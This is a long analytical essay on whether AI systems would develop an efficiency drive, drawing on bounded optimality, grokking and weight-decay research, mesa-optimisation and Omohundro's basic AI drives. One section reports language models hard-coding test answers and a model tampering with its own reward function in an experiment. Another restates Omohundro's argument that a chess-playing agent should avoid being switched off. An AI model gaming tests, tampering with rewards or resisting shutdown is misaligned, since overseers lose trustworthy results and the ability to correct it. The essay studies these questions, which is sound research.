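Learning becomes worthwhile when the shaper doesn't know everything about the environment in advance. In Omohundro's example of a choice between two levers with unknown payoffs, the best strategy is to try both for a while and then keep pulling the one that seems better. Deliberation, in which a system builds a model of its surroundings and reasons about it, becomes worthwhile when the system might face many complicated environments and has too little memory to store a full set of responses for each. It can instead store compressed models, find out which one applies, and work out the details for that one alone.

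Metareasoning comes only after all of these, when computation takes few resources and the system lasts long enough to benefit from tuning its own reasoning. Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011) lists some things it could cover, including time management, choosing what to train on, deciding whom to interact with, and delegating. It also lists boredom and curiosity, presumably because they move attention away from things that have stopped being informative. At the next stage, the system can model every aspect of its own behaviour and redesign itself completely. A system with enough computing power to calculate the fully rational action would not need to improve itself further.

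Even when computation is plentiful, these later stages are justified only if the environment rewards them. The machine on the line should keep moving left even if its designer gives it a supercomputer. Omohundro accepts this, and says that each kind of architecture is fully rational in some environments. He also expects diminishing returns, since the first bit of computation captures the broad structure of the environment and later additions capture only subtleties. A shaper should therefore stop adding computation when the next unit would use more resources than it brings in. He uses this reasoning to argue that insects persist alongside large-brained mammals because a small brain is a better use of resources in a simple enough niche.

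The progression is plausible, but it rests on a few toy environments and the ordering is unproven. It also describes only what a shaper would choose. *Minds Making Minds* goes further and claims that every limited AI will want to improve itself. The machine on the line is a counterexample, because it is extremely limited and doesn't want anything.

### When seconds have a price

An example with invented numbers shows when it helps to let a program weigh its own costs. The program has to answer a question, and after t whole seconds of thought its answer is worth 10(1 − 2^−t) points. The first second therefore adds 5 points, the next 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625. Each second also carries a penalty of 1 point.

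A designer who knows these figures will write a program that always stops after 3 seconds, because a fourth second would lose more points than it adds. The program's net score is 8.75 − 3 = 5.75 points. Russell and Subramanian prove more generally that, for their class of programs, when the penalty for time is fixed, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

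A different program could decide for itself when to stop. Before each second of thinking, it compares the points that second would add with the points it would subtract, and each comparison subtracts another 0.1 points. It makes four comparisons and stops after 3 seconds of thinking, the same time as the fixed program. But it nets only 5.35 points, because it lost 0.4 points working out when to stop, which the designer had already worked out.

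Suppose instead that a second costs 1 point on half of all occasions and 6 points on the other half. The possible results for a program with a fixed stopping time are:

| Seconds of thought | Worth of the answer | Net if a second costs 1 | Net if a second costs 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.75 | −9.25 | −1.75 |

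The best fixed program now runs for 1 second and averages 1.5 points. It can't detect whether the penalty per second is low or high, so it runs too briefly when the penalty is low and too long when it is high. The checking program still nets 5.35 points when the penalty is low. When the penalty is high, it makes one comparison, calculates that the first second would lose 6 points and gain only 5, and stops with a loss of 0.1. Its average is 2.625 points.

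The advantage is fairly robust, since the checking program would fall behind the fixed one only once each comparison took more than 0.55 points off its score. But if fewer than about one in 24 occasions were expensive, a program that always thought for 3 seconds would do better, and the designer should leave the comparisons out.

A program can track cost without metareasoning. It might read the price once, for 0.1 points, and then follow a two-line table: think for 3 seconds if the price is 1, and don't think at all if it is 6. This program would average 2.775, slightly better than the checking program, yet in Omohundro's progression it is only a stimulus-response system. The designer could write the table because she knew there were two prices and one kind of question. With hundreds of prices and many kinds of question, the table would become unmanageable, but the checking program could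 keep using the same comparison. So variable costs favour a program that tracks cost in some way, and a program that calculates becomes the better choice when the designer can't list the variations beforehand.

Even the checking program only responds to the penalty for each second it uses. If that penalty fell to 0.1 points, it would think for 6 seconds instead of 3. With no penalty, it would never stop, because another second always adds something. A system that wanted to use as little time as possible would behave quite differently. The checking program also couldn't take advantage of a faster chip that lowered the penalty per second, even if someone offered it one, since it can only think for another second or answer. It has no general aim of saving resources. It can't even tell whether its own comparisons are worth 0.1 points each, and trying to work that out would restart the regress.

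In this example, the designer, who knows why seconds matter, sets the penalty for each second. Some agents could work out the penalty for themselves. Suppose a program has 4 seconds to divide between two questions. The small question is worth 10(1 − 2^−t) points, as before, and the large one is worth four times as much. The best plan is to spend 1 second on the small question and 3 on the large one, which earns 5 + 35 = 40 points. If the designer knew both questions beforehand, she could get this result by having the program subtract 3 points for each second it used. It would then stop working on each question when another second would add only 2.5 points.

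If the questions arrive unannounced, a value assigned to each second beforehand will often be wrong. An agent could do better by considering what else it might do with each second. It would leave the small question early because it expected to need the time for the large one. Such an agent pursues efficiency instrumentally, like the robot that saved charge so it could deliver more parcels. Designs like this are worth the overhead when several tasks share the same resource and nobody can predict how valuable that resource will be. Omohundro predicts an efficiency drive in agents of this kind, though he expects them to go much further in saving resources.

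### Does the mind do the optimising, or its history?

Psychologists have borrowed bounded optimality to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that researchers should begin with the problem that a mental ability solves, make assumptions about the brain's limits, and derive the procedure that makes the best use of what the brain has. They can then test whether people behave as this procedure predicts, and revise the assumptions if they don't. For a single decision, the best procedure, or heuristic, is the h that maximises

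E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

Here u(result) is how good the resulting decision is, t is how long the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and λ is what those resources would be worth per unit of time if the person used them for something else. The expression has the same form as the stopping-time example, with λ as the price.

Lieder and Griffiths use the approach to explain behaviour that looks irrational. A person who hopes to win at least $5 can choose from seven gambles. She takes the second one, because all its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75, and never looks at the other five. One of them might have been better, but examining them takes effort. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Andrew Caplin and colleagues (2011) showing that, for some problems in which information is costly, the best strategy is to accept the first option that is good enough.

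The gambler probably hasn't calculated that her strategy is the best one. Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution, cognitive development and lifelong learning solve the problem in their formula, and that people rarely have to solve it themselves. They contrast this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 model of shopping, in which the buyer has to do the optimising, gathering prices from different shops until the expected saving no longer justifies another visit.

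In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ma and Woodford object that the wider research programme is still unclear about what it means by "rationality". The word can mean that someone reached a decision by conscious reasoning, or only that something is an efficient solution, however it arose. They accept that Lieder and Griffiths generally intend the broader meaning, but some of the research cited in the article comes from economics, where models of limited attention often read as if people deliberately decided what to notice. Ma and Woodford also complain that Lieder and Griffiths credit evolution and learning with finding the best heuristic without explaining how. To recognise that a heuristic is the best one, a learner would need to know the statistics of its environment, and no finite amount of experience can establish these with certainty.

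Replying to another commentator, Matteo Colombo, Lieder and Griffiths say they expect a person only to carry out a simple heuristic, not to weigh the benefits of a better decision against the effort of working it out. Evolution may have discovered the heuristic, or the person may have learned it or copied it from others. They also point out that always making the best trade-off between effort and accuracy would be even harder than always making the best decision, the same difficulty that Russell and Subramanian found in metareasoning. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people instead use further heuristics to choose between heuristics.

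This reply clarifies what the theory requires of people and handles some apparent counterexamples. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that people drive drunk and die taking selfies, which doesn't look like a good trade-off between effort and accuracy. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a resource-rational mechanism only has to do well on average across the situations a person might encounter. Their logic is sound, since the program that always thinks for 1 second is still the best fixed program even though it loses a point whenever the penalty for time is high.

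But if individual mistakes don't count against the theory that people are resource-rational, it is hard to say what would. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, argues that psychologists should separate resource-rational analysis as a research method from the claim that people are resource-rational. A researcher who can adjust the assumed limits of the brain until the model fits can make almost any behaviour look close to optimal. In Rahnev's analogy, people sprint 60 metres but jog 1,000, which shows that they adapt to their limits but not that they jog at the optimal pace. Lieder and Griffiths agree that the success of their method can't prove that people are resource-rational, and they describe the assumption of optimality as a way to generate hypotheses to test.

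So the theory leaves open how much of the optimising behind any particular ability happens in the person and how much happened earlier, and it may well be a mixture. Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, argue that a complete explanation has to include competition between mental processes for shared resources, as with the two questions competing for 4 seconds. They think this competition occurs over at least three timescales: a single episode, a person's development and the evolution of the species. Ma and Woodford also point out that people can shift their attention within seconds when the rewards change, whereas the way the early visual system encodes images seems to fit features of the natural world that change much more slowly.

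When someone adjusts within seconds, evolution can't have made that particular adjustment, although it may have built the mechanism that did. The program with the two-line table also adjusts as soon as the price changes, so speed alone doesn't show that the brain is comparing costs. A better test is to present a cost that neither the person nor her ancestors have met before. The exoskeleton experiment did this, and the walkers' quick adjustment would be hard to produce with a table of ready-made answers.

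## What does training make efficient in a neural network?

The walkers in exoskeletons could feel when a step took more effort, but a neural network usually gets no signal about the resources it uses. Training penalises the use of a resource if using more of it raises the loss or lowers the reward. Most of the resources a network uses, including electricity and processor time, don't affect either.

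### What training charges for

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A standard transformer does about the same computation for every token, whether the token completes a proverb or answers a hard sum. The later layers run even if the right answer is already present after the first few. Ordinary training therefore does not directly penalise the computation used on each token.

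The number of layers limits what the network can calculate, but the network's loss is no lower if it could have done the same calculation with fewer layers.

Training penalises long outputs only if the designer includes length in the reward, for example by deducting a point for every hundred tokens. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that people have already written, so the writers determined the text's length. Later stages often use a reward, but if it depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a correct answer of 200 tokens scores the same as one of 20,000.

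Training does commonly charge for large weights. Weight decay, in its simplest form, adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here the w's are the network's weights, and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. The square root of the sum in brackets is the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size. Reducing the norm doesn't normally save memory or time, because a weight of 5 takes up as much memory as a weight of 10 and is no quicker to multiply by. Designers use weight decay mainly because it often helps a network do well on new data.

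### Ten and nothing, or five and five

A small network shows what weight decay does. It has two inputs, both always equal to 1, and its output is w₁ + w₂. The target is 10. The weights (10, 0) and (5, 5) both output exactly 10, but their squared norms are 100 and 50. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

Suppose that training starts at (10, 0), measures prediction error as half the squared difference from 10, and takes steps of size η = 0.1. The error starts at zero, so only weight decay affects the first step, lowering the first weight to 9.99. The output is now slightly too small, so the next step raises both weights a little, because both inputs contribute to the output, while weight decay continues to shrink the larger one. The gap between the weights shrinks by 0.1% per step, halving about every 693 steps. Training ends with both weights at about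 4.975, slightly below 5 because the smaller weights reduce the penalty by more than they increase the error.

The network does two multiplications with either pair of weights, so training hasn't noticeably reduced the electricity it uses. A machine that could skip zeros would run faster with (10, 0). Nothing in the network represents economy either, because its two weights only multiply its two inputs, and neither input contains information about the size of the weights.

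Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version of this result. When weight decay is weak, and under some technical conditions, training first fits the data almost as if there were no penalty. Then, over a time proportional to 1/λ, it moves slowly towards solutions that fit equally well but have smaller weights. The theorem covers only optimisation, so it doesn't guarantee that the solution with smaller weights will do better on new data.

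The starting point also matters. If training starts at (0, 0) without weight decay, every step raises both weights equally and they still arrive at (5, 5). If it starts at (10, 0) without weight decay, they never move. Gradient descent can therefore lead to small weights even when training doesn't penalise large ones. This complicates the best-known attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its efficiency.

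### Two ways to add

That attempt concerns grokking, in which a network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly succeeds on those too. Power and colleagues discovered it in small networks trained on arithmetic. A typical task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The experimenters train the network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest.

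Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that two mechanisms, or circuits, compete inside the network. One memorises the training pairs, and the other carries out a general method of addition. Each produces logits, the scores that the network gives to possible answers. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally large logits with a smaller norm.

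The memorising circuit develops first, and the network gets all the training pairs right. The loss can still fall after that, because larger logits raise the probability the network gives to correct answers. Weight decay counteracts this by penalising large weights, which larger logits usually require. Once the general circuit has begun to form, it produces larger logits for the same penalty, so gradient descent strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit. Performance on new pairs then improves.

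Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient than the other but slower to learn. The general table never became dominant when they made it less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

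The theory also predicts that the two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, because each extra pair gives the memorising circuit more to store, while the general circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this and tested them on small transformers.

- **Efficiency.** Memorising should become less efficient as the dataset grows, and the general method should not. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random answers. For the general method, they used networks in which over 95% of the logits' size came from the known trigonometric method of modular addition. Both predictions held, although efficiency varied a great deal with the random starting weights.
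- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned to add should lose the ability if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. This happened, and accuracy on new pairs fell sharply around a particular size.
- **The strength of weight decay.** Changing λ raises or lowers the penalty on both circuits together, so it shouldn't affect which one wins in the end. Accuracy after ungrokking was indeed nearly the same for every strength tested.
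- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

Ungrokking is the strongest of these results. The network could already add perfectly, and the smaller dataset contained nothing that contradicted what it had learned. If networks kept any method that worked, we wouldn't expect this one to go back to memorising. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory only allowed for it and most runs didn't clearly show it.

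### Grokking after 2023

Later experiments supported parts of this account. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger networks have a smaller critical dataset size. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) analysed weight changes that leave the training predictions the same, such as moving from (10, 0) towards (5, 5). Only weight decay drives these changes, and Kim's equations for simple models imply a delay roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The delay in modular addition followed this scaling.

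Weight decay can also be too weak or too strong. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), none of the ten runs grokked when the weight decay strength, λ, was 0.001 or 0.01. All ten grokked at each of four strengths from 0.1 to 1, and did so about six times sooner at 1 than at 0.1. Only three runs grokked at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5. The runs at low strengths may have failed only because training stopped too early, since the predicted delay before grokking is very long at those strengths.

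The main revision concerns whether weight decay is necessary. Varma and colleagues knew that grokking sometimes happens without it, so they called their explanation incomplete and suggested that gradient descent alone might have a similar effect. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that grokking often fails without weight decay because of rounding error. The usual formula for turning logits into probabilities adds up exponentials. When the correct answer's logit is much larger than the others, the computer rounds the other terms away. The loss on that example becomes exactly zero, and the useful part of the training signal disappears. With a formula less prone to this error, networks grokked without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially during grokking.

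Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, said that their experiments refuted the link between grokking and weight decay. They trained a new network to copy the output probabilities of one that had already grokked a similar task. The new network generalised without weight decay while its weights grew, even when trained on 20% of the possible examples. This shows that weights don't have to shrink for a network to generalise. But the first network's probabilities carry information that ordinary training labels don't, so the experiment doesn't show which circuit a network ends up using when it learns from labels alone and training penalises large weights.

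Training can also penalise large weights in other ways. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced the penalty on squared weights with others, including one on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which favours solutions in which many weights are zero. Networks still grokked, although the Euclidean norm of their weights often grew.

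A variation on the two-weight network shows why the choice of penalty matters. Suppose the first input is still always 1, but the second is always 2. The weights (2, 4) and (0, 5) both give 10. The squared penalty favours (2, 4), with a total of 20 against 25, while the absolute penalty favours (0, 5), with a total of 5 against 6. If both inputs are later 2, the first pair gives 12 and the second gives 10. Which output is right depends on the rule that generated the data. If the rule is five times the second input, the right output is 10, and only the absolute penalty favours the weights that produce it.

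Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, prove an extreme version of this for problems with far more input features than examples, where relatively few of the features matter. They construct a family of penalties under which the solution always fits the training data almost perfectly. With penalties on one side of a threshold, the solution recovers the true rule, but with those on the other side it does no better than a model that gives every feature zero weight. A solution is therefore "efficient" relative to a particular penalty, and whether it generalises depends on how well that penalty suits the problem.

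The theory of circuit efficiency does not cover two other results. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a simple model in which one weak feature reveals the answer and many irrelevant features allow memorising. The weak feature takes a long time to learn, so generalisation can come late even without weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that grokked without weight decay and then, after about ten million steps on the same data, lost the ability to generalise.

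Circuit efficiency is still a good explanation of which mechanism training favours when it penalises the squared norm, but it isn't a general theory of why networks generalise. Varma and colleagues warned that "efficiency" is less well defined in realistic networks, where many circuits contribute to each answer. Even where the theory works best, it describes efficiency shaped by training, since the favoured circuit only adds numbers and doesn't represent the size of its own weights.

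### Optimised for, and optimising

A network could still contain something more like an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimise anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

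The definition is fairly strict, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

They argue that training is more likely to produce a learned optimiser when the network meets many different situations. Either training does the work in advance, by tuning habits for each situation, or the network does it when a situation arises. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Let P be the total work that training can do, N the number of situations that need different behaviour, x the work the network does in each situation, and f(x) the work needed to build a network capable of that. Each situation then gets

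(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits of optimisation. Suppose (the figures are invented) that P is 100 and that each bit of search by the network takes 10 bits of training to build, so that x can be at most 10. With five situations, a network of pure habits gets 20 bits in each, while one that only searches gets 10. With fifty situations, the habits get only 2 bits each and the searching network still gets 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and nobody knows the true f for a real network, but it explains why variety favours search.

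A second condition is pressure towards compact solutions. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space to store than a short procedure for solving mazes, so training that favours short descriptions might produce the procedure even if the network is trained on only one maze. Weight decay may add a little of this pressure, since Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on parameters as one source of a bias towards simplicity.

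They expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because searching takes time and the penalty favours working out good habits in advance, during training. Penalising computation could therefore make a network more efficient while making it less likely to contain anything that pursues a goal, including the goal of saving computation.

Whether a network learns to search also depends on its design. The network has to be large enough to hold a search procedure, and it helps if it can save intermediate results and return to them. Gradient descent also has to be able to reach the procedure by small steps, so training may never build one if a partial version performs no better than none. In 2019 these were theoretical considerations about future systems. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can now save intermediate results and build on them. This makes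 a learned search more feasible, but it doesn't show that any particular model has one.

A learned optimiser need not aim to reduce the quantity that training penalised. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that training rewards for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal would earn the same reward in training. Similarly, if training penalises distance and every short road happens to be paved, a delivery robot might learn to search for paved roads. It would be efficient on the training routes, but elsewhere it would choose a long paved road over a short dirt track.

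### Is reward a goal?

Even if a designer does include a cost in the reward, the network may not want to keep the cost down for the sake of the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training wouldn't turn agents into reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred receiving the reward signal without any pizza to eating pizza without the signal. But reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and those may be about pizza rather than the signal.

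A 2023 note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* limits its claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods. These methods raise the probability of actions that led to high reward, without building a model of the environment for planning. Critics think this leaves out too much. A planning program that searches for the moves with the highest predicted reward is designed to pursue reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments on the question, cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

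A further objection is that the outer training method doesn't determine what kind of network it produces. A policy gradient method could produce a network that has learned to plan for reward, and a method based on planning could produce one that pursues something else. This objection seems right, and it means that we can't give a general "yes" or "no" based only on which algorithm was used.

Turner argued in the essay that an agent would form other goals before it had any idea of reward. Turner has since conceded that a language model has already read about reward before reward-based training begins, so this training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still doubts that it will arise spontaneously.

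Recent language models exploit badly designed tests. When asked to write a program, some have written code that simply returns the answers the tests check for. People call this "reward hacking", but the phrase also covers tampering with the reward itself. A model that hard-codes answers has found an unintended way to pass, which doesn't show that it was seeking reward. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering, the model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That fits Turner's prediction, but an agent could also seek reward without tampering, and the experiment provides little evidence about that.

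A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions reward or the program that grades its work. This is better evidence that the model pursues reward than a high score is, since it suggests that the model represents the grading, but it doesn't establish the motive. A model that writes "To get a high reward, I should do this" could be talking loosely about doing well, echoing what people write about AI, seeking reward as a step towards some other goal, or wanting reward as an end. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to separate reward from the things that normally go with it and see which the model chooses.

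The answer affects what a model would learn from a length penalty. One model might acquire a habit of brevity, while another might want reward and write briefly because it expects the grader to count tokens. The second model would be pursuing efficiency as a means to reward, so we'd expect it to stop writing briefly if it learned that nobody was counting.

### What pursuit would require

Training can produce a network that pursues efficiency only if it penalises something the network can change by behaving differently. Weight decay doesn't meet this condition, because its penalty depends only on the weights and is the same whatever answer the network gives with them. A penalty on output length does, as does a fixed limit on tokens shared between several tasks. The limit can work without an explicit penalty, because a model that uses too many tokens on the first task will fail the last one.

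The network also needs information about its resource use. A language model's input includes the text it has written so far, so it could learn to track length. Its input doesn't include the electricity used by the machine it runs on, unless somebody supplies the figure. Tracking resource use must also work better in training than a fixed habit, which is more likely when tasks and the penalty for using the resource vary, as in the stopping-time example. Finally, gradient descent must be able to build the tracking mechanism through small improvements.

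A network could meet all these conditions and still have only a signal that tracks token use and makes it stop writing. To pursue efficiency instrumentally, it would also have to save tokens because it expects to need them for something else. Training in which several tasks share a token budget could favour this when the later tasks are hard to predict.

Final valuing, or saving for its own sake, is harder to explain because it would have to survive training alongside the tasks that the savings normally serve. A reward that deducts points for every token, even when the saved tokens have no further use, would allow it, but would also allow a habit of brevity or a desire for reward. The outcome would depend on what the network had learned before and which solutions gradient descent finds most easily.

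## Where do arguments for an AI efficiency drive change the meaning of "efficient"?

Omohundro has argued since 2007 that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will try to use its resources better, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His argument is sound under certain conditions, but some of his examples make it easy to confuse with a much weaker argument.

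### The drive and the balance principle

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, treats a rational AI system as a device for converting resources into expected utility. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Such a system can get more of what it values by acquiring more resources, or by doing the same tasks with the same resources but using them better. Omohundro calls the tendency to do the second the "efficiency drive" and lists it with drives towards self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

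An agent can ignore a drive in this sense, but it loses something by doing so. Omohundro therefore expects agents to follow their drives unless they have an explicit incentive to do otherwise. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that few people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so keeps nearly everyone out of trouble.

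Omohundro's agents pursue efficiency because a system finds and installs an improvement once and then benefits for the rest of its life. Self-Aware Systems adds that the total benefit is larger the sooner the improvement is in place. Some of the predicted improvements are ordinary software engineering. For example, a system might compress data in its main memory and unpack it in the small, fast memory next to the processor, which Omohundro thinks human programmers would find too complicated to bother with. Others are more speculative, such as rebuilding hardware atom by atom so that it uses less energy.

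To say how a system should divide a resource among its parts, Omohundro uses what he calls the resource balance principle. Suppose a system has a fixed amount of some resource and gives r₁ of it to one part, r₂ to another, and so on. If U is the system's expected utility, then at the best division

∂U/∂r₁ = ∂U/∂r₂ = … = ∂U/∂rₙ

Each term is the rate at which expected utility rises as that part gets a little more. If the rates differ, the system can gain by moving some of the resource from a part with a low rate to a part with a high one. (The equation assumes that every part gets some of the resource and that returns diminish. Where half a component is useless, the best division may leave a part out altogether.)

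Omohundro's example is the human heart and lungs, which compete for space in the chest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 25 units of space, a heart of size h contributes 6√h to expected utility, and lungs of size l contribute 8√l. An equal split gives a total of about 49.5. At that split, extra space adds utility at a rate of 1.13 per unit in the lungs and 0.85 in the heart, so space should shift from the heart to the lungs. The best division is 9 units for the heart and 16 for the lungs, which gives a total of 50 and makes both rates exactly 1.

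Omohundro introduces this example by asking the audience to imagine building a human body, so the imaginary builder does the balancing. In real bodies, natural selection set the sizes of the heart and lungs, and neither organ has a preference about its size. Yet Omohundro then predicts that a self-improving AI will rebalance itself as one of the first things it does. He therefore applies the same principle to a body that something else balanced and to a machine that balances itself.

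In 2012 he extended the comparison to ecological niches with equal biological payoffs, lines of business with equal profits, and company divisions with equal returns on investment. A finance director might well move money between divisions until their returns match. But animals can also spread out over two feeding grounds until each offers about the same amount of food per animal, and none of them needs to be aiming for equality. The equation describes where these processes tend to end up, whether or not anyone is trying to get there.

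### From surviving to wanting

In the 2012 account, Omohundro also says that the drives apply almost as strongly to systems with little computing power as to fully rational ones. His example is insects that simply respond to stimuli. They appear to act self-protectively, and they avoid predators expertly, even though their actions are, in his words, "completely pre-programmed".

This is a fair description of behaviour, and "appear" is a careful word. But elsewhere in the same account, Omohundro explains the drives as instrumental goals, which a system has because they serve its main goals. An insect with a fixed escape response hasn't derived that response from a goal. Its self-protection is like the shaped robot's left turn, which saved battery charge even though the robot didn't represent charge. If insects have drives, then a drive can be a tendency that selection left behind, and finding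 one in a system is no evidence of what the system wants.

Someone who puts the heart, the lungs and the insects together could easily arrive at the following argument:

1. Systems that waste resources lose out to systems that don't.
2. The advanced systems that remain will therefore be efficient.
3. Advanced systems will therefore want to become more efficient.

Omohundro never sets out the argument this way, and his main argument is different. The reconstruction is still useful because each line sounds like something he says, and the mistake is easy to miss when reading quickly. The mistake is the step from "will be efficient" to "will want to become more efficient". In the statement that the surviving systems will be efficient, "efficient" describes a measured property of those systems, but in the conclusion efficiency is a goal they pursue.

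The mail-sorting machine that Russell and Subramanian analysed shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that postal companies compete, and those whose sorters are slow or jam too often go bankrupt. After some years, every remaining sorter makes excellent use of its few seconds per letter but still follows a fixed routine. It wants nothing and isn't looking for a quicker way to read postcodes, although the company that owns it may be.

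The conclusion also contains the word "more", which the premises don't support. A filter that removes wasteful machines gives the remaining machines no reason to reduce waste further than the filter requires. Even the claim that the survivors will be efficient needs care, as the example of tall trunks in a crowded forest showed.

One could repair the argument by adding the premise that the surest way to get an efficient system is to build one that seeks efficiency. This is sometimes true, as with the program that had to divide its time between questions that arrived without warning. But the premise needs evidence about the particular tasks and whatever shaped the system, and the fact that the system survived competition doesn't provide that evidence.

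A machine's efficiency can still be evidence that its makers had a purpose. *Instrumental convergence*, a page on the idea that different goals lead to similar means, describes an explorer who finds a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, which carry electricity without loss. She can tell that an advanced civilisation made it before she knows what it is for, because very few unplanned processes would produce such cables. The machine itself need not be an agent for this inference to hold.

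### The bird and the bumper

Omohundro himself explains well why competition isn't enough. When he was young, his family had a car with a shiny bumper. A male bird saw its own reflection in the bumper, took it for a rival, and flew at it. The rival flew back at him and didn't leave. The bird kept attacking for hours and came back every day for a month.

The habit survived because the species hadn't evolved among shiny bumpers. If it had, males that ignored them would have had more offspring, and the habit would have disappeared. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the same reasoning to markets. Evolution and economic competition both put pressure only on weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting now. A self-improving AI, however, could examine its own design and remove a weakness that nothing has exploited yet. Omohundro adds that it would do so only if the repair didn't take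 too many resources.

This argument reverses the order of the weaker one, which starts with a system that is efficient because it survived and introduces a motive at the end. Here the system starts with a goal, can foresee that waste would get in its way, and becomes efficient as a result. Omohundro uses evolution as a contrast and doesn't need to claim that an AI would inherit anything from it.

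A common objection to predictions about AI drives doesn't address the efficiency drive. Zador and LeCun (2019), whose view *The Selfish Machine* discusses, argue that AI systems have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection didn't make them. That may be right about urges such as dominance or jealousy, but someone can accept it and still think an AI will save energy because energy helps it reach its goal. *The Selfish Machine* accordingly treats instrumental convergence as a separate reply.

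### The version that works

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues for self-protection using the example of an agent that wants to play good chess. It should try to stay on, because it would play no chess if someone switched it off. The equivalent argument for efficiency would be that an agent that wants to win chess games should make its search routine faster if that would help it win more of them.

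Spelled out, the efficiency version needs four premises:

- The system has a goal, in the sense that it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome.
- Some resource is scarce, and having more of it to spare would improve that outcome.
- The system can foresee that a particular change to itself would save the resource.
- The system is able to make the change.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to make the change. It will act on the reason if it chooses competently and the change is worth the trouble. When the cost and the saving are the only considerations, this means that

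v × s × n > k

where s is the amount saved on each use, n is the number of uses still to come, v is what a unit of the saved resource is worth to the agent, and k is the cost of finding and installing the improvement.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a chess robot could spend ten hours of computing time rewriting its search routine and would then save one minute per game. It would recover the ten hours after 600 games. If it expects to play 10,000 games, the rewrite saves about 157 hours overall. If it expects to play 100, the rewrite loses more than eight hours, and a robot that cared about winning would leave the routine alone. Omohundro is right that an improvement keeps saving resources, but the total benefit depends on how long the system will go on using it.

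The saved minute can also have no value, for example if the robot plays one game a day on a computer that is otherwise idle. Omohundro noted in 2012 that extra resources never reduce what a system can achieve, since it can leave them unused. That is true, but an argument for an efficiency drive has to show that extra resources help, not just that they do no harm.

Omohundro expects systems to think hard before rewriting themselves, because a change that subtly shifted their goals would look disastrous by their current goals. So k also includes the time an agent spends checking that a change is safe, which could be the largest part of k for a complicated system.

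Critics have mostly disputed the premise about goals. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the space of positions it searches. An ordinary chess program compares only moves on the board, which don't include rewriting its own code. It may have a goal of sorts, but it has no representation of its code or processor, so it can't predict or make an efficiency saving.

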